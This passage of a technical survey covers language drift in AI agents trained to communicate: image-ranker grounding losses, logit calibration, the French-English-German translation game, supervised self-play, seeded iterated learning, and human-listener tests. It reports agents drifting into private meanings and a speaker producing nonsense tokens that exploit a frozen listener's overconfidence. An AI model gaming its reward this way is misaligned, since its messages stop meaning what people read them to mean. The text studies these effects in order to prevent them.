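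Those agents were small and started without any language. With a pretrained ranker, the method has drawbacks. The ranker and speaker must share a vocabulary, developers need access to the ranker's gradients, and the ranker receives blends of words that never occurred in its training captions. A lower temperature reduces the blending but makes the gradients noisier. REINFORCE needs only the final score, so it also works when developers can query the ranker but can't access its gradients.

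### Retrieval, likelihood and raw similarity

A developer can also drop the distractors and reward only the similarity between the message and the target. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) does this with CLIP, setting the reward to 2.5 times the cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. With the invented scores, raw similarity is 3.0 for "child" and 1.5 for "punk" whatever the other pictures show, so this reward still penalises the swap when only the target contains a rock. But it doesn't directly reward a message for ruling out similar pictures.

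Dessì and colleagues compared three rewards by how often CLIP later found the right image among 100. Raw similarity reached 85.2%, a simple right-or-wrong reward 85.3%, and the softmax log-probability 86.2%. These differences are small, and retrieval accuracy is a poor measure of whether a particular word has drifted. Captioning researchers still use several kinds of reward. One baseline in *Re$^3$Cap* (2026), for instance, rewards CLIP similarity, and another rewards captions for retrieving images similar to the original.

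A third option is a likelihood conditioned on the image, such as the probability that a captioner gives to the message. This is closely related to the retrieval score. The ideal score for a softmax ranker is, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate image,

s(i, m) = log [ p(m | i) / p(m) ]

The ratio compares how likely the message is for this image with how likely it is in general. It cancels out the fluency of the message, because clumsy wording lowers both probabilities. This is why a grounding loss needs a language-model term beside it. With many random distractors, the log-probability of the target is close to this score minus log K. If β_LM and β_G are equal and both models are ideal, the two terms add up to

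β [ log p(m) + log p(m | i) − log p(m) − log K ] = β [ log p(m | i) − log K ]

Since log K is constant, this amounts to rewarding the message for its probability under an ideal captioner. The grounding loss and the picture-conditioned penalty thus use much the same information. Splitting the reward in two lets the language model learn from text without pictures and lets developers weight fluency and accuracy separately. Real rankers and small sets of distractors depart from the ideal, so the two methods may behave differently in practice.

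Ochiai and colleagues reverse the likelihood, scoring the image given the caption. Their listener produces its own caption for the same photograph and checks how probable its visual features are under each of the two captions. If the speaker's caption makes them at least as probable, the listener adopts it as a training target. If it makes them half as probable, the listener adopts it half the time. The method uses no distractors or shared task reward. When they replaced this rule with the listener's ordinary image-text matching score, or with random acceptance, the agents transferred less visual information. The agents were inventing a code, so the result does not show that the rule would stop an existing language from drifting.

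### Correcting words without training

Visual evidence can also steer word choice after training. In *Curing Semantic Drift*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) propose Dynamic Logits Calibration (DLC) for models that describe images. They use "semantic drift" for a narrower problem than a lasting change in vocabulary, in which a description follows the picture less and common patterns of text more as it gets longer. They observed that when the model chooses a wrong word, one that fits the picture is often still among its top candidates.

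At each step, DLC takes the most likely next words, typically 30 to 50 of them. It uses CLIP to compare the image with each word alone and with the recent text plus that word, then averages the two similarities to get S. It also keeps a running average, B, of how well the recent text has matched the image. A candidate's raw score, or logit, changes from L to

L′ = L × exp[ λ σ( (S − B) / (1 − B) ) ], with λ = α (1 − B)²

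The function σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the maximum strength (it is unrelated to the margin in VSE++). Suppose a model slightly prefers "punk", with a logit of 10.0, to "child", with 9.8. If B is 0.25, α is 3, and the average similarities are 0.20 for "punk" and 0.28 for "child", the new logits are 22.6 and 23.2, so the model now prefers "child". The multiplier is always above 1, so the formula works as intended only for candidates with positive logits. It would make a negative logit more negative, and would lower it more for a word that fits the picture better.

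Chen and colleagues tested DLC on several models, including LLaVA-1.5. With descriptions of up to 512 tokens, the share that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52.3% to 38.4%. With a 64-token limit, it fell from 25.2% to 20.9%, which fits the idea that the problem grows with length. In a separate timing test with 50 candidates per step, DLC increased the time per description from 3.64 to 5.35 seconds. Scores on code reasoning and arithmetic dropped slightly.

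None of these models had trained with a partner. If a speaker has thoroughly replaced "child" with "punk", "child" may no longer be among its top 50 candidates, so DLC cannot choose it. Even if DLC can choose "child", the listener may have learned the swap too. Correcting only the speaker would then make its messages clearer to people but cause the listener to misread them.

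## The translation game: drift measured with and without pictures

Lee and colleagues tested whether their grounding loss helps words keep their English meanings in the translation game, where the speaker translates French into English and the listener translates that English into German. They used this game because measuring drift requires a known correct version of every message, which negotiations and guessing games rarely have. The dataset contains each sentence in all three languages, so researchers can compare the speaker's English with the correct translation.

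The game produces two BLEU scores. The German score measures how well the pair does its task, and the English score measures how far the speaker has drifted.

### French to German by way of English

Each agent first learned to translate on its own from IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. The agents then trained together on Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. The joint training used only the French and German captions, and Lee and colleagues held back the English ones for scoring.

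The speaker's task reward was the log-probability that the listener gave to the correct German caption after reading the message. This reward is more informative than the 1 or −1 of a picture-guessing game. If the message leaves out the colour of a jacket, the German word for that colour becomes less likely and the reward falls a little. The speaker learned from this reward with REINFORCE. The listener learned by ordinary supervised training to produce the correct German from whatever the speaker wrote, so it could adapt to any change in the speaker's English.

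Neither agent received the photograph. Only the image ranker did, in the grounded versions of the experiment.

Lee and colleagues also limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Without the limit, the speaker tended to repeat the same word, because nothing rewarded it for stopping. Overlong messages lower BLEU on their own, so the limit makes a fall in English BLEU easier to interpret. It also suppresses one kind of drift in every version of the experiment, so the results probably understate how far agents would drift without it.

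The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Lee and colleagues used the German score on a separate set of captions to decide when to stop each run.

| Language model in the reward | English BLEU | English BLEU with grounding | German BLEU | German BLEU with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint practice | 27.18 | – | 16.30 | – |
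| None (task reward only) | 12.38 (0.67) | 14.20 (1.58) | 24.51 (1.48) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| WikiText103 (Wikipedia) | 21.63 (1.25) | 23.65 (1.91) | 26.88 (0.12) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.66 (0.34) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.60 (0.27) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 24.75 (0.40) | 27.67 (0.39) | 28.08 (0.73) |

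With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points while the English score fell by 14.8. Changes in the speaker contributed little to the German gain. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, the German score still reached 22.37, probably because the listener had been trained on talks and could now adapt to captions. Training the speaker too added another 2.1 points but cut its English score by more than half.

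In this game, the constrained agents did better at both readable English and the translation task. Every version with a language model or a ranker scored higher in German than the version with neither, and the best came within three points of a model that Lee and colleagues trained to translate French directly into German, which scored 30.73. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by narrowing the range of languages the agents have to search.

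### Which words changed

In this experiment, "punk" replaced "child" in 15 of 35 sentences. For a French caption about a child sitting on a rock, one speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The listener translated this as "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen", which matched the German reference exactly, so the task reward did not penalize the faulty English. The same speaker also called a toddler eating a snack a "punk", and the listener got the child and the table right but had the child reading a book.

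Lee and colleagues saw no such substitutions in speakers trained with both a language model and grounding. This is encouraging, but they don't report how many substitutions each version made.

For each part of speech, they counted how often the speaker used the exact word from the English reference. They did this on IWSLT talks, not on captions.

| Kind of word | Task reward only | With language model | With language model and grounding |
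|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model mainly restored the small grammatical words. It barely improved nouns and verbs, and the speaker used a third fewer of the right adjectives than without it. Adding the ranker restored the adjectives and raised the figure for verbs by eight percentage points.

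The language-model reward probably causes the loss of adjectives, because it usually rises when the speaker leaves out an optional word. For a picture of a man in a black jacket, the speaker with a language model wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and the colour disappeared from the German translation too. The grounded speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". The word "black" makes the sentence less probable as English but easier to match to the photograph.

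These percentages are the experiment's best evidence that the ranker protects content as well as style, but they are rough, since a speaker that wrote "kid" for "child" would get no credit. Lee and colleagues also give no figures for the speaker before joint practice, so the table compares the methods but doesn't show how much each speaker lost. Some of the missing words may also be vocabulary from the talks that the speaker forgot while the agents practised on captions.

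With the task reward alone, the speaker used common words too rarely, possibly because they help little in choosing which German sentence to produce. With a language model reward, it used them too often. The speaker with both came closest to its original word frequencies. The next table shows the effect on the Multi30k development captions, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Messages | Different tokens used | Distinct tokens as a share of message length |
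|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 3,046 | 0.91 |
| Speaker before joint practice | 2,867 | 0.87 |
| Task reward only | 3,197 | 0.65 |
| With language model | 2,438 | 0.78 |
| With language model and grounding | 2,550 | 0.84 |

Grounding removed much of the remaining repetition within messages. It did less to restore the range of vocabulary. The speaker with a language model used 429 fewer tokens than before joint practice, and adding the ranker recovered only 112 of them.

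### How much the pictures contributed

On its own, the grounding loss looks weak. It raised English BLEU by 1.8 points, from 12.38 to 14.20, when the speaker had started at 27.18. But BLEU is a poor instrument for judging it, because it measures wording and not meaning. The score combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a message that also occur in the reference. Take the reference "a child sitting on a rock formation" and score three possible messages as single sentences:

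| Message | BLEU |
|---|---|
| a punk sitting on a rock formation | 64 |
| a kid sitting on a rock formation | 64 |
| child sit on rock formation | 0 |

The wrong noun and the harmless synonym get the same score. The third message keeps the whole meaning but scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. In practice, BLEU is computed from counts pooled over a whole test set, so one such message does not bring the total to zero, but the metric still rewards exact wording. A speaker with the right content words and broken grammar would score badly. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the small gain from grounding alone. The recall of nouns and adjectives would have been a fairer test, but they report it only for speakers trained with the task reward alone, with a language model added, or with both a language model and grounding added.

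Replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on COCO captions raised English BLEU by 3.4 points, more than the 2.0 points gained by adding the image ranker to the Wikipedia model. With the caption-trained language model, the ranker added only about 1.2 points. The ranker was also trained on captions, so part of its 2.0-point gain may have come from favoring text that sounds like a caption.

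These gains are also close to the spread between runs. Adding the ranker improved English BLEU in all five comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, but with three runs per version, each gain was less than two standard errors. The average gain is more convincing, at about 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.45 if the reported spreads are accurate. Grounding probably improves English BLEU slightly in this game.

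Lee and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.02) between grounded and ungrounded speakers for every language model. From each set of three runs, they took the one with the median German score, then compared the speakers sentence by sentence. This shows that two particular trained speakers differ, but not that two new speakers trained from other random seeds would differ in the same way.

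The experiment measured how close the messages were to reference captions. No people took part, so it did not test whether a person would understand the messages.

### Photographs the ranker had already learned from

Lee and colleagues stress that the pretraining talks do not overlap with the game's captions, but the ranker's training data do, because the ranker learned from Flickr30k and Multi30k is an extension of Flickr30k. To build Multi30k, Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016, *Multi30K*) took all 31,014 Flickr30k photographs, chose one of the five English captions for each, and paid professional translators to translate it into German without seeing the picture. The organisers of a translation competition added the French versions in 2017, according to *CUNI System for the WMT17 Multimodal Translation Task* (2017).

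So the agents practised mostly on photographs that the ranker had already learned to match with captions. Those captions probably included the English sentences that Lee and colleagues withheld from the agents. If the ranker had partly memorised these pairings, it would give extra reward to messages that resembled the original captions. The speaker would then get some indirect supervision in translation, beyond any general knowledge of how words relate to images.

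Comparing the language models gives a rough check on how much this overlap matters. The Flickr30k language model had the same overlap, yet it gave no better English than the COCO one (24.85 against 25.05), so seeing those captions was evidently no great advantage for a language model. Lee and colleagues did not run the equivalent comparison for the ranker, which would have required training one on COCO photographs.

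Overlap with the test photographs is less of a concern, because the ranker played no part in producing or scoring the test translations and so could not have inflated the BLEU scores directly. When Faghri and colleagues trained their VSE++ ranker on Flickr30k, they held out 1,000 photographs for validation and 1,000 for testing. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017) describes a later Multi30k test set with 1,000 newly collected photographs. Lee and colleagues do not specify which test set they used.

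### Replaying human translations

The following year, Lu and colleagues used the same game to test methods that need no pictures during training. They trained the speaker with a version of Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE and ran each method with five random seeds.

One of these methods is supervised self-play, in which the agents keep studying human examples while they practise the task. The training loss is

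L = L_game + α L_human

L_game measures the errors in the German, and L_human is the ordinary translation loss on the pretraining talks. The weight α sets how much the human examples count. Lewis and colleagues had already done something similar by alternating imitation with practice when training their negotiators.

The human examples protect the meanings of words as well as the grammar, because each pairs a French sentence with its English translation. If the speaker starts to write "punk" for "enfant", its loss rises on every talk in which a human translator wrote "child". Supervised self-play is close to the comparison missing from the 2019 experiment, a constraint that uses the French sentence but no picture. In their appendix, Lu and colleagues show that supervised self-play amounts to minimising a KL divergence from human translations to the speaker, the opposite direction to the usual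 KL penalty.

How well it protects against drift depends on the examples. Words that are common in captions but rare in talks appear in few pairs, and the talks don't show how a caption should read.

### Seeded iterated learning

The other method, seeded iterated learning (SIL), doesn't use the human examples after pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the idea from research on how human languages evolve as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. Languages with regular structure are easier to learn from a small sample, so they are more likely to survive.

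In the translation game, SIL starts with the pretrained agents as the "student" and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student pair to make a "teacher" pair.
2. Train the teacher pair on the task for 4,000 steps, during which its English may drift.
3. Let the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, and train the student speaker to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
4. Train the student listener for 300 steps to produce German from the student speaker's messages.

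The student speaker learns the task only by briefly copying a teacher speaker that was trained on the task reward. Lu and colleagues expect the student to pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss the odd ones. Each round begins with the student from the previous round. When they instead reset the student to the original pretrained model every round, the task score soon stopped improving.

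The table below shows the results of their own runs. Fluency is the negative log-likelihood of the English under a language model trained on COCO captions, so lower numbers are better. For the retrieval column, an image ranker used the English message to try to pick the right photograph out of 20.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | Fluency (lower is better) | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
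| Before joint practice | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Only the listener practises | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, message length limited | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
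| SIL | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

SIL raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and left English BLEU unchanged. Training on the task alone raised German by 11.4 points but lowered English by 14.9. (The paper's text gives this loss as 10.2 points, which does not match its results table.) Supervised self-play showed a tradeoff between the two languages. With α at 5, English improved slightly, but German was 3.7 points lower than with SIL. With α at 0.1, German was almost as good as with SIL, but English fell by 10 points. With α at 1, the two methods were close, with SIL about a point ahead in German.

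Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards a caption language model that received neither the French nor the picture. It gave worse English and worse German than no constraint. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards varied output, because they say more exploration makes drift worse. When they kept only the reward for probable English, both scores were better than those of the unconstrained agents, but the speaker still drifted more than with SIL.

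Two further observations support their account of why SIL works. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable under the language model than that of the teacher it had just copied, so imitation did seem to filter something out. When they stopped the loop after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the task score kept rising, so SIL has to keep running because it leaves no lasting resistance to drift.

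The length of each phase also matters. In the small game with five-property objects, SIL beat the other methods on both the task and the correct use of words, but only when the teacher had a moderate amount of practice. With too little practice, imitation kept interrupting task learning, and with too much, the teacher had already drifted before the student copied it. Surprisingly, very long imitation did no harm when the student copied the teacher's chosen messages, but it did when the student copied the teacher's full word probabilities, which let it learn the teacher's quirks more exactly.

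This kind of filter should remove irregular language better than language that is consistently wrong. A teacher that writes "table table table" in some messages and not in others is hard to imitate in 200 steps, but one that calls every child a "punk" is regular and so easier to imitate. The student starts out with a habit of saying "child", which somewhat favors the old meaning, but no step in the loop compares the word with a picture or a human translation.

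### Retrieval accuracy as a measure of drift

The retrieval column partly tests this, because retrieval depends much more on what a message says about the photograph than on its exact wording. With SIL, fluency improved from 2.49 to 2.15 but retrieval accuracy stayed flat (21.9% before, 21.7% after), so the messages became more fluent without describing the photographs any better. With supervised self-play at α = 1, retrieval rose to 23.7% and fluency got slightly worse. The two-point difference in retrieval is small but larger than the spread between runs, and it fits the idea that training on human sentence pairs limits drift in meaning better than imitating another agent does.

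All of these accuracies are low. Guessing at random would give 5%, and the speaker's English before joint practice gave 21.9%. By contrast, the best VSE++ model picked the right photograph for about half of human captions even with 1,000 candidates. Either the ranker in the translation game was weak or the speaker's translations had already lost much of the information that identified the picture. Lu and colleagues don't report the ranker's accuracy on human captions, which would have given a ceiling for comparison.

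Retrieval does not isolate semantic drift either. When Lu and colleagues limited message length, accuracy for task-only training rose from 9.7% to 18.9%, although a length limit does not restore the meaning of any word. The limit does remove clutter, such as the full stops at the end of "a nice baby smiles of another child......", a message from an unconstrained speaker. That message kept almost all the meaning of its reference, "a cute baby is smiling at another child". Much of the fall to 9.7% may therefore come from the effect of such clutter on the ranker.

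In individual messages, speakers trained with either picture-free method still made mistakes in meaning. Where the reference was "a female playing a song on her violin", the pretrained speaker wrote "her violin", but the supervised self-play and SIL speakers both wrote "his violin". For a man climbing a rock wall in a harness, the SIL speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained speaker had also failed on this sentence, writing "a man named after a rock man". Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to poor pretraining and the lack of grounding, and note that rare words still drifted.

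They also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English captions. When participants could see the French sentence, they preferred SIL to the pretrained speaker in 60% of comparisons, and supervised self-play did equally well. When they saw only the English, they preferred the pretrained speaker to SIL 59% of the time. This could mean that joint practice made the translations more accurate but the English slightly worse, although SIL's better fluency score is evidence against the decline in English. The samples were too small to settle the question, and none of the differences between these three speakers was statistically significant. Participants clearly preferred all three to the speaker trained on the task alone, and they preferred human captions to everything else.

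### When replay stops working

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained agents with supervised self-play for longer and found a sudden, reliable collapse in the English score after about 150,000 steps. The results table could not show this because it gives each run's scores at the point where its German was best. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

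Lu and colleagues suspected that the speaker's two learning goals conflicted, because the human examples came from talks while the task used captions. To check, they measured the angle between the changes that the two losses would make to the speaker's parameters. Early in training, the directions of these changes were unrelated. Around the time of the collapse, they began to point in opposite directions, so each step towards better German undid some of what the human examples taught. The timing fits the suspicion, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how such a conflict sets off the drift.

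SIL avoided the collapse, but its speaker assigned much lower probability to human translations of the French captions than a speaker trained with supervised self-play did. A SIL speaker can therefore write English that scores as fluent under a language model while giving low probability to what people would have written. This is expected, since SIL never goes back to training on human text.

Their combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, trains the teacher on the task and the human examples together. The student only imitates the teacher, so the two conflicting losses never act on it directly. With α at 0.5, the method matched the others in German, ended with the highest English BLEU and did not collapse. It gave human translations a higher probability than SIL did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. A run of 200,000 steps took 24 hours, the same as supervised self-play,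 compared with 18 hours for SIL and 17 for training on the task alone.

The researchers also tried a simpler combination, mixing human examples into the data that the student imitated. Training became unstable, and even the best mixture did not match the combined method. They suggest that a student has trouble finding regularities in data that contain two different kinds of English.

### Why the 2019 and 2020 results don't rank the methods

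The picture-free and grounded results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in more than the presence of pictures. SIL kept all of its English BLEU, whereas the grounded speakers of 2019 ended 0.9 to 3.5 points below their starting scores, even with a language model. But with only a length limit as protection, the speaker lost 14.8 points under REINFORCE and 6.0 under Gumbel-softmax. This gap of almost nine points is several times larger than any gain from the ranker. The later, Gumbel-softmax speaker also started with better English, and its other training settings were different.

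The results table in the SIL paper makes the grounded agents look somewhat worse than they were. Lu and colleagues used the version that scored best in German in the 2019 experiment, and its English BLEU was 24.75. The version with the COCO language model scored only 0.2 points lower in German, and its English BLEU was 26.24, less than a point below the pretrained speaker's.

A fair comparison would train all the methods with the same optimiser, starting from the same agents, and would include a grounded version. Lu and colleagues used a ranker to measure drift but not to train against it. It is also unclear whether a grounding loss would add anything to supervised self-play. The photograph may add little because the French sentence already contains nearly everything the English message should say, and the human translations link its words to English ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to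 an agent that has to describe what it sees, because it has no French sentence to translate.

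## Tests with human listeners in picture-guessing games

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people could pick the target in the two-picture game using messages that trained speakers wrote. They collected 400 guesses for each speaker. Participants saw messages from several similar speakers mixed together, which made it harder to learn any one speaker's habits.

The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes in which characters such as Mike and Jenny sit by fires, wear hats and run from bears. People wrote about six captions for each scene, usually describing different things in it. Captions for photographs tend to repeat one aspect of the picture, which would leave a speaker less to choose from.

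### How far true captions get a listener

Lazaridou and colleagues first measured how well people do with human captions, using 50 rounds per condition. On the difficult pairs, where the two pictures resemble each other, guessing would find the target 50% of the time. Listeners found it 81% of the time when given a random caption of it, and 97% of the time when a person who could see both pictures chose the most useful caption.

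Describing the target in correct English is therefore enough to score about 81% in this game, and scoring higher depends on choosing what to mention. A good captioner that has never practised the game should come close to that score, and a speaker that practises should exceed it if its words keep their meanings.

### Accuracy with the training partner and with people

The table gives results on the difficult pairs. The "training partner" is the listener that learned alongside the speaker.

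| Speaker | Training partner | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 98% | 50% | +48 |
| Captioner, no practice | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioner fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 62% | +20 |
| The same, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | +10 |
| Reward plus captioning loss, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | +23 |
| Reward plus captioning loss, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | +21 |

Practice made every speaker better with its partner and worse with people. The most successful pair used a code that told people nothing.

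The KL penalty towards the captioner and the captioning loss both use the picture to limit drift in the speaker's English. The captioning loss works like supervised self-play in the translation game, in that the speaker keeps learning from human captions while it practises. The weight in the table sets how much those captions count. Both methods left the speaker 7 to 9 points below the plain captioner's 78%. This gap is between two and three standard errors if the guesses are independent, so it is probably real.

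Like the captioner, the fine-tuned speaker received only the target picture, so it could not adapt its message to a particular distractor. This limited how much it could gain from practice, but it does not explain why people understood it less often than before fine-tuning.

Both methods differ somewhat from the grounding losses used in the translation game. The captioning loss trains the speaker on sentences that people wrote and does not score the messages the speaker sends in the game. A ranker would score those messages, but Lazaridou and colleagues did not add one to the joint training. Their results therefore show that two related uses of the picture were not enough to prevent drift in word meaning.

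### Measuring the three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues proposed measuring structural drift with log p(m), the message's log-probability without the picture. For semantic drift, they proposed log p(m | image), the message's log-probability given the picture, and the share of the message's words that also occur in human captions of that picture. They calculated this share for single words, excluding common function words, and for three-word sequences.

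| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m given image) | Single words shared | Three-word sequences shared | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 78% |
| Reward only | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 62% |
| Reward, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 69% |
| Captioning loss, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 71% |
| Captioning loss, weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 69% |

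The two log-probabilities, log p(m) and log p(m | image), only partly measure how useful a message is to a human listener. Raising the weight of the captioning loss from 0.1 to 1 improved both by at least seven nats, but people were no better at guessing the picture. Like the language-model penalty, log p(m) does not detect swaps between equally common words, and log p(m | image) also falls when a description is unusual, even if it is true.

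Word overlap has other flaws. The speaker with the lower captioning weight shared more single words with human captions than the captioner did, although one of its messages was "mike is jenny on the the tent". That message contains the right words, and word order doesn't affect the count. Another trained speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, which counts as a match if a human caption of the same scene mentions a tree. A true remark that appears in no human caption scores nothing.

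Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether each measure separated the messages that people understood from those they did not. Single-word overlap did so significantly for six of the nine speakers, and log p(m) for three. Log p(m | image), the closest of these measures to a grounding score, did so for none, probably in part because it does not take the distractor into account. "Mike is wearing a hat" can be a very probable caption for the target but does not help the listener if Mike wears a hat in both pictures.

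They measured pragmatic drift with the last column of the first table, the partner's accuracy minus people's. This is their only measure that involves a human reader, but it doesn't isolate pragmatic drift. Garbled or false messages also raise the difference if the partner has learned to cope with them. A weak partner can also hide drift. When the messages were random human captions, the agent listener scored 74% and people 81%, so the difference starts at −7 points even though nothing has drifted.

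### True captions with private meanings

To test whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker choose one of up to five human captions of the target instead of writing its own message, so every message was fluent and true. They trained this speaker together with a listener three times, letting task reward change more of the agents each time.

| Parts that task reward could change in the speaker, besides its listener's language component | Training partner | People | Difference |
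|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses a caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| The same, plus its image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| The same, plus both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

In one test round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was equally true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had gained an extra meaning between the speaker and listener, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target was the darker picture.

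Even a limited choice of captions is more than enough for such an agreement. The listener needs one bit of information to choose between two pictures, and a choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, regardless of what the captions mean. If the pair settles on using captions that mention hats for darker pictures, the listener can identify the target even when the caption's literal meaning doesn't distinguish the two pictures.

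Part of the agents' improvement may have come from the listener getting better at matching captions to pictures, rather than from drift in word meaning. This could happen if its image network kept learning, and it began at 88%, below the human level. But better vision in the listener would not explain why people's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. If people fail only when a caption fits both pictures and they have to guess, that drop means the share of ambiguous captions rose from 16% to 24%. The drop is just under two standard errors if each figure rests on 400 guesses, so the trend is suggestive, and the hat example shows how it could arise.

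A score for literal fit cannot detect this. "Mike has a hat" is a human caption of the target, so both raw image-text similarity and log p(m | image) should rate it highly. A ranker that chooses among pictures can detect it only if the actual distractor is one of its candidates. Both pictures then fit the caption equally well, so the target's probability is one half and the grounding loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the ranker's other candidates are random scenes in which Mike is bareheaded, the caption scores well and the loss does not penalize the private meaning.

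Without human listeners, it is hard to tell pragmatic drift from other changes. In *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021), speakers that learned to describe colours informatively matched human word choices less closely than a simpler speaker did. The paper suggests pragmatic drift as a possible cause for one of these speakers. But a speaker that learned by imitating people in the same game also matched less closely than the simpler speaker, which suggests that at least part of the effect has another cause.

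### A frozen listener as the reward

A frozen listener cannot develop private word meanings with the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions and then froze it. For each pair of pictures in training, they chose the target caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. Such a listener works much like an image ranker whose only other candidate is the game's distractor.

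The frozen listener's accuracy predicted human accuracy well. Across the nine speakers, the two differed by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 11 points for the co-trained listeners. The largest gap was for the speaker with the KL penalty, which scored 77% with the frozen listener and 69% with people.

They then retrained several speakers with the frozen listener supplying the reward.

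| Speaker | Listener giving the reward | Frozen listener's accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Co-trained | 77% | 69% |
| KL penalty | Frozen | 81% | 75% |
| Captioning loss, weight 0.1 | Co-trained | 71% | 71% |
| Captioning loss, weight 0.1 | Frozen | 80% | 68% |

The frozen listener helped only one of these two speakers, although Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that it helps the weaker ones. People's accuracy with the captioning-loss speaker fell by three points, which could be chance, while the frozen listener's rose by nine. Before retraining, people and the frozen listener had been equally accurate with this speaker. Once the frozen listener's choices became the reward, its accuracy overstated people's by 12 points. Both speakers remained below the untrained captioner's 78%.

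The speakers that did best with human listeners left the captioner unchanged and learned only to choose among 20 of its captions. The best of these reached 86% with a co-trained listener and 87% with the frozen listener.

Freezing the listener has since become a standard precaution. *Know your audience* (2022), which trains a speaker to be understood by one listener and not another, freezes both listeners to prevent co-adaptation and pragmatic drift. But a speaker can still learn a frozen listener's mistakes. Wang, White and colleagues showed this in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), using a game with three pictures of coloured shapes. They trained the listeners on correct descriptions, then froze them. The speaker started with no English and had no language-model penalty.

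When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens found in the descriptions, it scored 99% with its training listener and 80% with a separately trained one. When it could use the roughly 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, it scored 98% with its training listener but 37% with the other, where chance is 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it produced then came from the shape descriptions. Wang and colleagues traced this to the listener's overconfidence. The listener gave firm answers to strings unlike its training data, and the speaker found strings that produced the right answer.

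Averaging the answers of up to 30 listeners narrowed the difference, because listeners trained on different data gave different answers to nonsense. With 30 listeners, the share of shape-description tokens rose to 48%. This test used other models in place of people, and a pretrained speaker with a language penalty would be less able to produce nonsense. The experiment still shows that correct training data and frozen parameters are not enough to make a listener a safe reward.

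Frozen models and people seem to diverge on disfluent text. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) compared how accurately a retrieval model and people matched captions to images, using 100 sets of images. For most captioning systems, the two accuracies rose and fell together. The exceptions were human-written captions, on which the model did poorly, and disfluent captions from two systems, which the model could match to the right image but people struggled to interpret.

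### Many partners instead of one

A direct human test of a grounding loss would train two agents together, with and without an image ranker, and compare how accurately people guess the pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did later studies with human listeners, though those studies tested other ways to keep agents from agreeing on private word meanings.

In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) gave each agent many partners. They stored copies of speakers and listeners from earlier stages of training. They then trained a central listener to understand all the stored speakers, and a central speaker to be understood by all the stored listeners. New agents practised with these central agents and joined the collection. Between rounds of practice, the new agents also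 studied a set of 5,000 human captions. A speaker that uses a caption about a hat to mean "the darker picture" earns little reward unless most of the stored listeners interpret the caption the same way.

The game used photographs, with nine distractors for each target. In 1,000 games per method, people understood the central speaker more often than speakers trained by any of the other methods, including seeded iterated learning. Gupta and colleagues also paired speakers and listeners from five separate training runs. Accuracy barely fell when partners came from different runs, whereas it fell a lot for agents from an earlier method with a fixed population. This is good evidence against private conventions, since agents trained separately are unlikely to develop the same ones.

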